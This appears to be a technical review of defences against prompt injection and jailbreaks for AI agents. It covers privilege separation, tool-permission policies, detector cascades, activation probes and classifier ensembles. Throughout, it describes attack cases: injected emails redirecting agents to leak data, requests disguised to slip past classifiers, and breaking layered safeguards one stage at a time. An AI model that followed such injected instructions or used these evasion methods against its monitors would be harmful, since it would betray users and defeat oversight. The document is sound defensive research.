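A guarantee for one agent also does not automatically extend to a team of agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, each protected by CaMeL but without security policies. A coordinator obtained job applicants' details from a database agent and included a summary of them in its instruction to a notification agent. The notification agent treated the coordinator as its user, so its privileged model received an injection from the database as part of a trusted request and added a step that emailed the applicants'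 details to the attacker.

To fix this, the team sent instructions and untrusted values between agents through separate channels. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate across five models was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL independently, and zero with the separate channels.

### Passing on only restricted types of data

In CaMeL, the privileged model plans without knowing what the untrusted text contains. This works badly when the next step depends on that text, as when a coding agent must fix a bug that a stranger has reported. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) therefore lets the quarantined model pass some information back. It may return a whole number, a decimal number, a true-or-false value, or a choice from a list the developer wrote in advance. None of these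 can contain an instruction written by the attacker. The developer can also permit lists of such values, but has to limit their length, because a long enough list could encode a message.

The quarantined model could give Maria's assistant the first and last days of her leave as numbers, and the privileged model could compare them with her calendar. The planted email could make those numbers wrong, but they couldn't contain a request for a resignation letter.

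Jacob and colleagues tested the method on three agents. The first two used GPT-4o and the third used GPT-5.2.

| Agent | What the privileged model receives from untrusted text | Tasks completed, before and after | Attack success, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | Median scores for how relevant and favourable a product's reviews are | 21.8% → 22.4% | 31.7% → 0% |
| Calendar scheduling | Meeting times from a fixed set of slots | 90.0% → 91.0% | 63.0% → 0% |
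| Bug fixing | The type of bug, with file and line numbers | 68.3% → 45.0% | 98.9% → 0% |

The defence did not measurably reduce the agent's performance in the first two cases, because a score or a time slot contains most of what the agent needs. A bug report is much harder to reduce to numbers and categories. To recover some of the lost detail, an isolated planner proposed three possible repairs, and a judge that could read the report chose one and returned only its number. Even so, the agent fixed about a third fewer bugs than it did without the defence.

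The zeros apply to attempts to give the agent new instructions, but not to lies. A dishonest reviewer can still give a good product a bad score, although using the median limits the influence of any one review. Jacob and colleagues treat such deception as separate from prompt injection, which is reasonable for defining a guarantee, but the distinction may not matter to a shopper who ends up with the wrong product.

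### Progent's tool permissions

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that is easier to add to an existing agent. The agent's model still reads everything, but software checks each of its tool calls against a policy, a list of rules that allow or forbid a tool depending on its arguments. The software blocks any call that no rule allows. For Maria's out-of-office reply, the policy might allow the assistant to read mail and save drafts. If the planted email hijacked the model, the software would block the call to send the letter and return an error message, and the assistant could carry on with the reply.

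Nobody could write a separate policy by hand for every request, so a language model writes it from the user's request. It can also revise the policy during the task, but by then it may have read an injection. Progent therefore compares the old and new policies using a solver, a program that can determine whether one set of logical conditions implies another. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows. The software accepts a revised policy *P*′ automatically only if:

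*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

A revision that limits Slack messages to one recipient passes this test, but one that permits a new tool fails it and needs approval from a person or from a rule the operator set in advance.

With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, Progent reduced attack success from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though it automatically approved every policy expansion. Attack success was 2.5% when Progent kept its first policy unchanged, and zero when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion. Only 6% of policy revisions were expansions, so the reviewer had few to consider.

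*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand, and that malicious tool results could lead to looser policies. The solver detects the loosening, but the approver still has to recognise which requests are malicious. Progent also doesn't protect the agent's written answers, and it can't stop an attack that needs only permitted calls. If Maria's policy allowed email to any address, a hijacked model could email the attacker.

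### CapLite and the limits of small models

CaMeL needs a model that can write a working program, and Progent normally needs one that can write a sound policy. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested whether small models can do either, using 15 downloadable models, 13 of which have between 1.7 and 12 billion parameters.

The results were poor. With CaMeL, the share of episodes (attempts at a task) in which the model failed to produce a program that ran was above 15% for eight of the models, and reached 68% for one. With Progent, the models' policies let attacks through on 14 of the 15 models and blocked between 25% and 77% of the changes that agents tried to make while under attack. Bad programs mostly left the user's task unfinished, whereas bad policies also compromised security. Larger models in this range didn't write more reliable policies. In the Qwen3 family, attack success under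 Progent rose from 3.0% for the smallest model to 14.2% for the largest, apparently because the larger models were also easier to hijack.

In Xu and colleagues' own system, CapLite, the model writes neither a program nor a policy:

1. Ordinary software uses the verbs in each tool's name and description to decide whether the tool only reads information or can change something.
2. The model lists up to ten changes to make, based only on the user's request and the tool descriptions. It leaves blanks for values that it has to look up.
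3. The model looks for those values using tools that only read.
4. Software extracts possible values from the results. The model fills each blank by choosing one of them, and writes any free text, such as the body of an email.
5. Before each change, software checks that every value determining whom or what it affects, such as a recipient or an amount, appears exactly in the user's request. Otherwise, it refuses the change or asks the user to confirm the value.

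CapLite could save Maria's out-of-office draft without interrupting her. It would ask her to confirm the address before emailing her deputy, because the address appears only in a message. Untrusted text can still affect dates, free text and the assistant's final answer.

Xu and colleagues compared CapLite with CaMeL, Progent, IPIGuard and DRIFT. In the last two, the model plans its tool calls in advance. The table shows AgentDojo results averaged over the 15 models.

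| Defence | Utility without attack | Utility under attack | Attack success | Tokens per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 50.2% | 16.66% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 40.6% | 4.85% | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 40.1% | 35.7% | 3.12% | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 35.7% | 34.9% | 1.54% | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 27.2% | 0.14% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 29.0% | 0% | 17,100 |

No attack succeeded against CapLite in 13,935 attacked episodes. CapLite's design makes this result almost certain, so it is mainly evidence that the software works as intended. The count excludes the one AgentDojo attack that only tries to insert a sentence into the final answer. CapLite doesn't defend against that attack, and in one recorded case it repeated the attacker's sentence.

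CapLite's advantage over CaMeL in average utility under attack, 29.0% against 27.2%, comes mostly from Granite 4.2 8B, which usually failed to write a program for CaMeL. Without that model, the averages would be 29.0% and 28.7%. CaMeL was clearly better on Gemma 4 12B, at 55.5% against 42.0%, because that model wrote programs reliably and programs can repeat steps or choose between them. CapLite's saving in tokens is more convincing, since it used 18% as many as CaMeL and fewer than the undefended agent.

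The security check explains only part of CapLite's low utility. On eight of the models, removing the check raised utility without attack from 25.6% to 31.2% and let 106 of 7,432 attacks succeed. The undefended agent reached 47.2% on the same models. Much of the remaining gap came from poor planning, such as leaving out a change the task needed.

### CaMeL on stronger models

Models that plan better should lose less utility under CaMeL, and Peters-Gill and colleagues found some evidence of this. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial tasks for teams of agents, protecting each agent with CaMeL lowered the task completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The average loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

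CaMeL ran without security policies in those tests, so a fully protected version would probably be less useful. Garby and colleagues report that turning the policies on halves CaMeL's utility on AgentDojo's banking tasks. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 AgentDojo attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 31.0% of the tasks under attack. In the same comparison, Progent completed about 54%, but a few attacks succeeded.

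Stronger models also make the benefit harder to measure. On the version of AgentDojo for teams, none of 949 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that this result reflects the limits of the benchmark's attacks, since large tests with adaptive attackers have found successful attacks on every frontier model they included. The case for using CaMeL with such a model therefore depends on attacks that AgentDojo doesn't contain.

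CaMeL is expensive to run on larger models too. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that CaMeL with GPT-4o used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median AgentDojo task.

### What still needs updating

Architectural defences have a strong advantage over detectors when attackers invent new wording. An attack can keep working while a company such as Sangfor updates its detector. CaMeL and CapLite don't need an update, because their checks don't use the wording of the attack. Progent's checks on tool calls don't need one either, although new wording might still influence how its policy is revised.

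The work comes instead from changes to the application. CaMeL's privileged model has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any, so someone must describe the output format of every new tool. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add these descriptions to both of their benchmarks, and consider this a modest, one-time job for each set of tools. Security policies take more judgement. Willison quotes the CaMeL paper's warning that users have to write and maintain them, and doubts that ordinary users can do this well.

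Type-directed separation needs a new set of permitted values for each kind of task, and the set for bug fixing took considerable testing. CapLite automates more of this by deriving its rules from the tools' descriptions. Its decisions about which tools can change something matched independent labels for all 74 AgentDojo tools. But if a new tool's name and description used only unfamiliar verbs, such as "dispatch", CapLite would block the tool until someone extended its list of verbs. A misleading description would be more dangerous, because CapLite might treat a tool that changes something as one that only reads.

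Before a CaMeL program runs, CaMeLoT checks every possible path through it against rules such as "never delete mail before Maria has approved it". If a path breaks a rule, the privileged model receives that path and tries to repair the program. Checking first avoids using tokens on a plan that would fail halfway through. However, the method simplifies loops, so it can reject some safe programs.

On balance, this kind of updating seems easier to manage, because operators choose when to add a tool and can test the new policy first, whereas the timing of detector updates depends on attackers. But an application that gains new tools every week might need more maintenance with CaMeL than with a detector. Operators also have to fix flaws in the defence itself, such as the leaks that Garby and colleagues found.

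### Tasks that don't fit a fixed plan

The main objection to these designs is that some requests don't make clear what the agent should do, which Ma and colleagues also raised about limits on tools. Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to do whatever a to-do email from Alice says. The email asks the agent to summarize recent messages and post the summary to Slack. No model could have planned those steps before opening the email, and a rule against following instructions in email would prevent the agent from doing what the user asked.

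Beurer-Kellner and colleagues largely accept the objection. They think general-purpose agents built on current language models probably can't offer reliable guarantees, and they recommend building more limited agents for particular jobs. This is good advice for a company that wants an assistant to schedule meetings, but it doesn't help someone who wants a single assistant to deal with a whole inbox.

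Progent instead lets permissions grow during the task. Its first policy for Alice's email would allow only a search for that email. After reading it, the model would propose adding the tools for reading other messages and posting to Slack, and the user would approve them. If one of the other messages contained an injection asking the agent to forward the inbox, forwarding it would also need the user's approval. The user could refuse, but this request would arrive in the same way as the legitimate one. Willison argues that people who face frequent requests soon approve everything, so the low rate of requests on AgentDojo, 6%, is important. The rate could be much higher for open-ended work, since many of AgentDojo's tasks state a clear goal.

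CaMeL can handle some uncertainty without asking, because its programs can include loops and branches. For example, it can write a program for "Reply to every customer who asks for a refund" before the number of customers is known. Type-directed separation can handle further cases, where a number or category is enough to choose the next step. Neither can handle Alice's list, because it could contain any request.

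For such a task, someone has to decide whether to trust the text. Garby and colleagues' language has an explicit command for marking outside data as trusted, so a reviewer can find every place where a program does this. Maria could mark Alice's email as trusted and leave the rest of her mailbox untrusted. An attacker who took over Alice's account could then give instructions to the assistant, so Maria would still need to limit the assistant's tools.

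## Cascades and the argument for modular defences

If Maria marks Alice's email as trusted and also limits her assistant's tools, she is relying on two defences, and her application may add a third that scans incoming mail. A modular defence consists of parts like these, which the operator can add, remove or replace separately. The argument that modular defences reduce the trade-offs among accuracy, cost and ease of updating has four premises:

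1. Cheap parts can settle most of the traffic, so expensive parts run only occasionally.
2. Different parts make different errors, so one part catches attacks that another misses.
3. An operator can change one part without harming the rest.
4. An attacker can't easily defeat all the parts together.

Any of these can be false while the others are true. For example, two small classifiers trained on the same data need little compute but may well miss the same attacks.

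### The arithmetic of combining detectors

Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of attacks and wrongly flag 1% of harmless emails. The application can block an email if either detector flags it, or only if both do. The combined error rates depend on this choice and on whether the detectors make their errors on the same emails.

| Rule for blocking | Errors | Attacks missed | Harmless emails flagged |
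|---|---|---|---|
| Either detector flags | Independent | 1% | 1.99% |
| Either detector flags | Coincide | 10% | 1% |
| Both detectors flag | Independent | 19% | 0.01% |
| Both detectors flag | Coincide | 10% | 1% |

If either detector can block a prompt, an attack gets through only when both miss it. If each misses 10% of attacks and their errors are independent, this happens 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). If their errors coincide, the second detector adds nothing. Requiring both to agree before blocking almost eliminates false alarms but lets through every attack that either one misses.

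Real detectors usually fall somewhere between these extremes. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two detectors with miss rates *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> that examine the same input:

joint miss rate = *m*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub> + *ρ* × √(*m*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *m*<sub>1</sub>)*m*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *m*<sub>2</sub>))

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the two detectors' misses. For two detectors that each miss 10%, the formula simplifies to 0.01 + 0.09*ρ*. A correlation of 0.4 gives a joint miss rate of 4.6%, nearly five times the rate for independent detectors but less than half the rate for one detector.

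Adding detectors also adds false alarms. If five detectors each wrongly flag 1% of harmless emails, and their errors are independent, a system that blocks any email flagged by at least one of them will block 1 − 0.99<sup>5</sup>, or about 4.9%, of harmless emails. If one email in 1,000 is an attack, that is about 49 false alarms per attack, compared with about 10 for a single detector. To bring the total back to 1%, the operator would have to raise the thresholds until each detector flagged only 0.2% of harmless emails, and each would then miss more attacks. A fair comparison between one detector and five therefore keeps the total false positive rate the same.

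### What a cascade saves

A cascade runs a cheap check on everything, followed by an expensive check on what the first one flags. If the checks cost *c*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>2</sub> per email and the first escalates a share *e* of the emails, the average cost is:

cost per email = *c*<sub>1</sub> + *e* × *c*<sub>2</sub>

Checking 100,000 emails costs about $2 with the larger Prompt Guard 2 and $80 with GPT-5-mini as a judge. A cascade that ran Prompt Guard 2 on every email and escalated 5% of them to GPT-5-mini would cost $2 + 0.05 × $80 = $6.

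A false alarm in the first stage leads only to a second check, so the operator can set a low threshold there. When attacks are rare, almost everything the first stage escalates is harmless, so *e* is roughly that stage's false positive rate. A rate of 5% works well in a first stage, though it would be intolerable in a detector that blocked Maria's mail.

However, a cascade can't catch an attack that its first stage labels as safe. If the first stage were the larger Prompt Guard 2, with the threshold that Biswas used, even a good judge would miss most of the instructions placed inside documents, because it would never receive them.

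### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

The best-documented cascade in commercial use developed from a simpler pair of detectors. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one classifier that checks users' prompts and another that checks the model's answers as it writes them. Both are trained to detect attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Language models generated the training data by following a "constitution", a written list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. The paper compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, which assumes that attacks missed by one layer will be caught by another.

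People competing for cash rewards attacked an early version for more than an estimated 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that gets detailed answers to nearly all of a set of harmful test questions. But that version refused too many legitimate requests. A later one refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% without the classifiers. It raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. The version that withstood the human attacks is therefore not the one with acceptable increases in refusals and computation.

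*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses in the pair of input and output classifiers. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through harmless text so that the input classifier didn't recognise it. They could also get the model to answer in terms that seemed innocent to the output classifier, which hadn't read the question. Such disguises made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on difficult science questions normally, but 49% under one attack that used them and 32.3% under another. Because the size of the loss varied, a better disguise might preserve more of the model's ability.

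The solution was an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt, then reads the answer together with the prompt and can stop the answer at any point. In tests with human attackers, it had about half as many serious vulnerabilities per query as the pair, but cost 50% more to run because a larger model read the answers. Merging the two classifiers improved detection because each had examined only half of the exchange, and some attacks were recognisable only from the whole.

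To reduce the cost, the team built a cascade of two exchange classifiers. The first cost about a third as much as the second and escalated about 10% of the traffic. If the second costs 1 unit, the formula gives:

cost = 1/3 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.433

The first stage accounts for 0.333 ÷ 0.433, or 77%, of this, which matches the share that Cunningham and colleagues report. The new system cost 5.4 times less than the single exchange classifier, but a newer classifier model and more efficient software accounted for a threefold reduction, so the cascade contributed a factor of about 1.8. The formula predicts 2.3. The difference may come from rounding or from overheads that the formula leaves out.

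With 77% of the cost in the first stage, escalating less traffic could save little more. The team needed a much cheaper first stage.

### A probe that reads the model's internal states

An activation probe can be very cheap because the protected model has already done most of the computation. Cunningham and colleagues used a linear probe, which estimates the probability that an exchange is harmful after each token *t*:

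*p*<sub>t</sub> = *σ*(*W* · *h*<sub>t</sub> + *b*)

*h*<sub>t</sub> is a list of the model's internal states at that token from every layer. The probe multiplies each number in the list by a learned weight from *W*, sums the results and adds a learned constant, *b*. *σ* converts the total to a value between 0 and 1, as in SecAlign's loss.

This takes about 2 × layers × width operations per token. For a model with 46 layers and a width of 4,096, that is about 377,000 operations. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

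Training the probe is harder than running it, because each training label describes a whole exchange but the probe has to give a score while the model is still writing. A harmful answer and a harmless one may begin with the same sentences, and ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 0.5 throughout that shared opening. The team made two changes to avoid this.

First, they averaged the total before *σ* over 16 tokens, so that a single odd token couldn't cause an alarm. During use, a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens does the same job and takes less memory. Second, they gave each position in the exchange a different weight in training. If *z*<sub>t</sub> is the averaged total at position *t*, its weight is:

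*w*<sub>t</sub> = *e*<sup>*z*<sub>t</sub></sup> ÷ (sum of *e*<sup>*z*</sup> over all positions)

If an exchange has only two positions, with totals of −4 and 2, their weights are about 0.2% and 99.8%. Training therefore gives little weight to the innocent opening of a harmful answer, but heavily penalises confidently flagging any part of a harmless answer as harmful.

The team compared detectors on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from human attackers, with each detector set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the probe. The probe did better than the smaller classifier from the cascade and almost as well as the larger one, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Probes that read fewer layers did worse.

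A probe works only with the model it was trained on, because each weight in *W* belongs to a particular position in that model's internal states. Another model may have more layers or a different width, and even a retrained model of the same size may represent harmful content with different numbers. Anthropic used one probe on Claude Sonnet 4 for these experiments and another on Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the final system. A separate classifier reads text, so it can guard a new model without being retrained.

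A probe's test results on one model don't reliably predict its results on another either. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked models fitted with simpler probes that each read one layer. A probe on the middle layer blocked none of the optimised jailbreaks on one model and 49% on another. The prompt classifier in the same experiment blocked 96% on both.

### The production system

Anthropic's final system runs the probe on every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. If *z*<sub>probe</sub> and *z*<sub>classifier</sub> are the two detectors' raw scores, the final score for an escalated exchange is:

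*z*<sub>final</sub> = 0.55 × *z*<sub>probe</sub> + 0.45 × *z*<sub>classifier</sub>

The system is therefore a cascade with an ensemble as its second stage. Because the two parts share a final score, replacing either one may require new weights and a new threshold.

In December 2025, Anthropic ran the system alongside live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges. The probe itself uses almost no compute, so the formula gives 0 + 0.055 × 1 = 0.055, compared with 0.433 for the previous cascade. This 7.9-fold reduction matches the eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report. Combined with the earlier factor of 5.4, it means the system uses less than one-fortieth of the compute of the single exchange classifier.

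The 40-fold saving is measured against the team's most compute-intensive system. Against the original pair of classifiers, the saving is about 29-fold. The newer classifier model and better software contributed a factor of 3 to the 40-fold saving, so the cascade and the probe account for about 14-fold. That is still very large, and strong evidence that a first stage using little compute can handle most traffic on its own. But only a company with access to its model's internal states can use this kind of first stage.

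The table compares the four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets a system to answer more than five of eight harmful test questions in at least half as much detail as an unprotected model would.

| System | Relative computation | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per 100,000 queries | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 1.9 | 0.073% |
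| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

The final system refuses about 0.05% of requests, slightly more than the 0.036% to 0.038% for the two systems before it. Cunningham and colleagues emphasise the improvement from the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but their own version of the older pair refused only 0.073%, so the improvement over that version is much smaller.

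Human attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. It also had the lowest rate of high-risk vulnerabilities, with one found in 198,000 queries, but a single discovery is too few to show that it is more secure than the earlier systems. Assuming discoveries are independent, testers would find at most one vulnerability in that many queries about 48% of the time if the final system were as vulnerable as the earlier cascade, and about 12% of the time if it were as vulnerable as the original pair.

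Anthropic also changed the tests before evaluating the two cascades. It replaced four of the eight questions, gave attackers sample questions with their scoring criteria, and shifted more of the reward to universal jailbreaks. The samples probably helped the attackers, while the smaller rewards for partial successes may have led to fewer of them. The systems also guarded different Claude models. The results are therefore better evidence that the final system takes much less compute to run, with no obvious loss of security, than that it is the most secure of the four.

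### Whether different parts miss different attacks

Cunningham and colleagues combined the probe with a separate classifier partly because their rankings of recorded jailbreak attempts were less alike than those of two separate classifiers. All three had learned from similar data, so the difference probably arises because the probe reads internal states instead of text. The probe and the larger classifier together also stopped more attacks than either did alone, and more than the two separate classifiers did together. The team tuned each combination's weights on the test data, so the results are somewhat optimistic, but equal weights worked nearly as well for the probe and the larger classifier.

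*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) provides a more direct test by studying checks on an agent's proposed actions, such as deleting a database. The checks were a set of 174 pattern rules and four language models acting as judges. The test included 560 actions that the checks should block.

| Pair of checks | Miss rates alone | Expected joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses |
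|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers. If *g* is the geometric mean of the checks' miss rates, which for two checks is the square root of their product, then:

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(*g*)

For the two judges, this is ln(0.052) ÷ ln(0.105), or about 1.3. For the rules and the judge, it is about 2.1. Choosing judges from different companies made little difference, since those pairs were still equivalent to at most about 1.6 layers. An operator with one judge may therefore gain more from adding rules than from adding a second judge, even if the rules are less accurate by themselves.

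That advice depends on the rules covering the right threats. The rules missed 53% of a separate set of actions involving cloud services and infrastructure, which they weren't designed for. Yang then added rules for cloud services, which reduced the rules' overall miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting referrals to a human as misses. But the new rules caught nothing that any combination of three judges had missed, so the rules' own score improved without making the whole defence any better.

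Judges make the same mistakes partly because some attacks are hard for all of them to recognise. This shared difficulty explained between 32% and 62% of their excess joint misses, depending on how Yang measured it. The errors of the rules and the judges showed no clear correlation, but the data were too limited to establish that they were independent. None of the test actions came from an attacker who was adapting to the checks.

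Alotaibi and Ahmed used adaptive attacks on seven safeguards against jailbreaks, including a classifier, two probes, a test for improbable text and a protective system prompt. They attacked each safeguard separately and recorded which of 100 harmful requests succeeded. For pairs of safeguards that didn't include the classifier, the correlations between results were between 0.49 and 0.65. But when they ran the same attack repeatedly with no safeguard, the results of different runs had an average correlation of 0.62, because some requests are easier to get answered than others. The experiment therefore can't show whether the safeguards share weaknesses.

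The researchers also assembled the safeguards into one system and compared its results with estimates based on testing each safeguard separately. Wherever enough attacks succeeded for a useful comparison, more got through than estimated. The assembled system also refused 83% of harmless test prompts, compared with an estimated 60%. One possible reason is that some safeguards change the prompt, so later ones receive different text from what they were tested on. Many of the harmless prompts were counterparts of harmful ones, so ordinary traffic would presumably cause fewer refusals. Even so, operators should test the whole system rather than estimate its performance by multiplying the error rates of its parts.

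### Two combinations of unlike parts

Meta built its open-source LlamaFirewall from parts that check different things. Prompt Guard 2 scans incoming text, AlignmentCheck reviews the agent's reasoning and actions, and CodeShield looks for insecure code the agent has written (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025, *LlamaFirewall*). Developers can add their own checks by writing a pattern rule or a prompt for a judge model.

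Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components* gives the example of a travel-planning agent that reads a web page containing an injection. Prompt Guard 2 may recognise the attack's wording and discard the page. If it doesn't, AlignmentCheck can still stop the agent when it starts sending the user's data to a stranger instead of planning the trip. In another example, a coding agent copies an insecure database query from a popular web post. The post contains no injection for Prompt Guard 2 to detect, but CodeShield can reject the resulting code.

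Gentyala (2025), in *Securing Application-to-Application Traffic with AI/AGI/ML-Powered Virtual Firewalls*, gives these results for LlamaFirewall on AgentDojo:

| Defence | Attack success | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.63% | 47.73% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.53% | 47.01% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.89% | 43.09% |
| Both | 1.75% | 42.68% |

Prompt Guard 2 lets through 43% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, and AlignmentCheck lets through 16%. If they worked independently, attack success with both would be 17.63% × 0.43 × 0.16, or about 1.2%. The actual figure is 1.75%, so their misses probably overlap somewhat. Adding Prompt Guard 2 to AlignmentCheck seems worthwhile, because it stops about 40% of the attacks that AlignmentCheck misses and reduces completed tasks by only 0.4 points. AlignmentCheck causes most of the loss in completed tasks. According to *Cybersecurity for Agents*,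 AlignmentCheck caught 83% of attacks and wrongly flagged 2.5% of harmless cases in one of Meta's private tests.

AlignmentCheck monitors the agent after Prompt Guard 2 has let a text through, so it can catch attacks that the classifier missed. But the two don't form a cascade, because AlignmentCheck has to run on nearly all the traffic, which takes a lot of computation for a large model. CodeShield does contain a cascade. Gentyala reports that a quick pattern search settles 90% of inputs in about 60 milliseconds and that the rest need a fuller analysis taking about 300 milliseconds, which makes the average about 84 milliseconds.

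The second combination shows that adding different kinds of filter doesn't always improve a defence. *Efficient Jailbreak Mitigation Using Semantic Linear Classification in a Multi-Staged Pipeline* (Rao, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of filters built around a support vector machine (SVM), a simple classifier that here uses the frequencies of words and short phrases. The other filters are a search for similar stored attacks and two larger classifiers, one for toxic language and one for jailbreaks. Any of the filters could block a prompt.

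The three parts together blocked 1,405 of 1,456 attacks, or 96.5%. The SVM alone also blocked 96.5%. Assuming that the two tests used the same attacks, the other parts caught nothing that the SVM had missed. The search for stored attacks also seems to have added nothing to the larger classifiers, which blocked 50.6% of attacks with or without it.

Rao and colleagues report that no attack succeeded against the full system, but that result depended partly on the protected model, which resisted the 51 attacks that the filters let through. They also describe the SVM's false positive rate as low, but they seem to have misread their own table. "Harmless" is the positive class in that table, so the 96.5% they cite is the share of attacks blocked. The SVM wrongly blocked 13% of harmless prompts.

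When tested alone, the larger classifiers wrongly blocked 5.5% of harmless prompts. If the errors were independent, the SVM and these classifiers together would block about 18% of harmless prompts (1 − 0.870 × 0.945). Removing the larger classifiers would then reduce false alarms without letting through any more of the test attacks. They might still be useful against attacks that the test didn't include.

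### Attacks on all the parts at once

An attacker facing several defences needs one text that gets past all of them and still works on the model. These requirements can conflict. Disguised injections were less effective in both the *LLMail-Inject* contest and Biswas's experiments, and the disguises that got past Anthropic's original classifiers lowered the model's scores.

How much protection a second detector adds depends on what an attacker can learn from a failed attempt. Suppose two independent detectors each pass one in 100 versions of an attack. An attacker who learns only whether a version got through both will need 10,000 attempts on average. If the system also reveals which detector blocked each version, the attacker may be able to work on one detector at a time and need only a few hundred attempts. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite research in which attackers defeated a set of safeguards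 by breaking its stages one after another. An operator can make this harder by giving the same refusal, after the same delay, whichever detector blocked the prompt.

Adding parts also does little if an attacker already knows how to get past most of them. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiments, attacks succeeded 74% of the time on the unprotected model. Of the system's seven parts, only the classifier helped much, reducing this rate to 3%. A safeguard that queries the model with several altered copies of the prompt reduced it to 65%, and the other five made no clear difference. The test for improbable text blocked every prompt that ended in a known string of near-nonsense, but none of the fluent prompts that the attack generated.

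The classifier was also weaker against a different attacker, a language model that rewrote its own prompts. This attacker used a thirtieth of the computing budget, and 19% of its attacks succeeded. The protected models in these experiments were small and old, and newer models would on their own resist more of the attacks. But the change from 3% to 19% shows that an operator can't identify the strongest part of a defence by testing it against only one kind of attacker.

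Anthropic's results give more support to the idea that combined defences are hard to beat. Four of the attacks on its original pair of classifiers got answers to all eight test questions, as did one attack on the single exchange classifier. Nobody in the reward programme managed this against either cascade. However, Cunningham and colleagues say that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the first cascade, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. The combination therefore made attacks harder but not impossible. Ball and colleagues' theorem implies that no number of weak filters would be enough in the worst case.

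Attackers can also exploit the software that connects the parts. During tests of the 2025 system, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a programming error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had correctly flagged an answer. Each added part needs similar connecting code, which the operator has to test along with the detectors.

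Rewording an attack may get it past the detectors, but it doesn't get round a limit on tools, so attackers would find it harder to defeat both. The detectors would still be useful for protecting what the assistant writes.

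## Ensembles and routers of specialist detectors

A cascade runs the same detectors in the same order on every prompt. An operator could instead keep a collection of specialists, each trained on different attacks, and add another when new attacks appear. The collection can work as an ensemble, which combines several detectors' scores into one decision. It can also have a router, which chooses the detectors that examine each prompt. Both designs rely on the operator being able to add a detector without harming the rest, and experiments on two systems, BAGEL and SCOUT, give some evidence on whether this is possible.

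### How BAGEL combines small classifiers

BAGEL is the detector that Hassan and colleagues propose as a way to avoid choosing among accuracy, low cost and ease of updating. The name comes from bootstrap aggregation, a method in which each model in a group trains on a different random sample of one dataset. BAGEL's members train on entirely different datasets instead. The system has four steps:

1. The team fine-tuned nine copies of Prompt Guard 2, Meta's 86-million-parameter classifier, each on one public dataset of attacks and harmless prompts.
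2. They gave each member its own threshold, chosen to maximise F1 on examples that the member had not trained on.
3. When a prompt arrives, BAGEL picks some of the members at random, normally five. With the optional router, a small language model called DistilBERT picks the member that seems to suit the prompt best, and BAGEL picks the others at random.
4. BAGEL recentres each member's score on that member's threshold, averages the results and flags the prompt if the average is high enough.

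Recentring matters because members can have different thresholds. A score of 0.4 raises an alarm if the member's threshold is 0.2, but not if it is 0.7.

Running BAGEL takes little computation, and the amount depends on how many members it consults, regardless of its total membership. One member processes about 197 prompts a second on an A100 processor, so five running in turn on one processor could handle about 39. The team puts the size of five members at 430 million parameters, apparently excluding their embedding tables, and each member takes up 1.04 gigabytes.

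### Adding a tenth member

To simulate a new kind of attack, Hassan and colleagues trained a tenth member on WildJailbreak, a dataset of disguised harmful requests that none of the other members had trained on. They also retrained the router to include the new member. With the router choosing one member per prompt, F1 on 2,210 further WildJailbreak prompts rose from 0.70 to 0.92.

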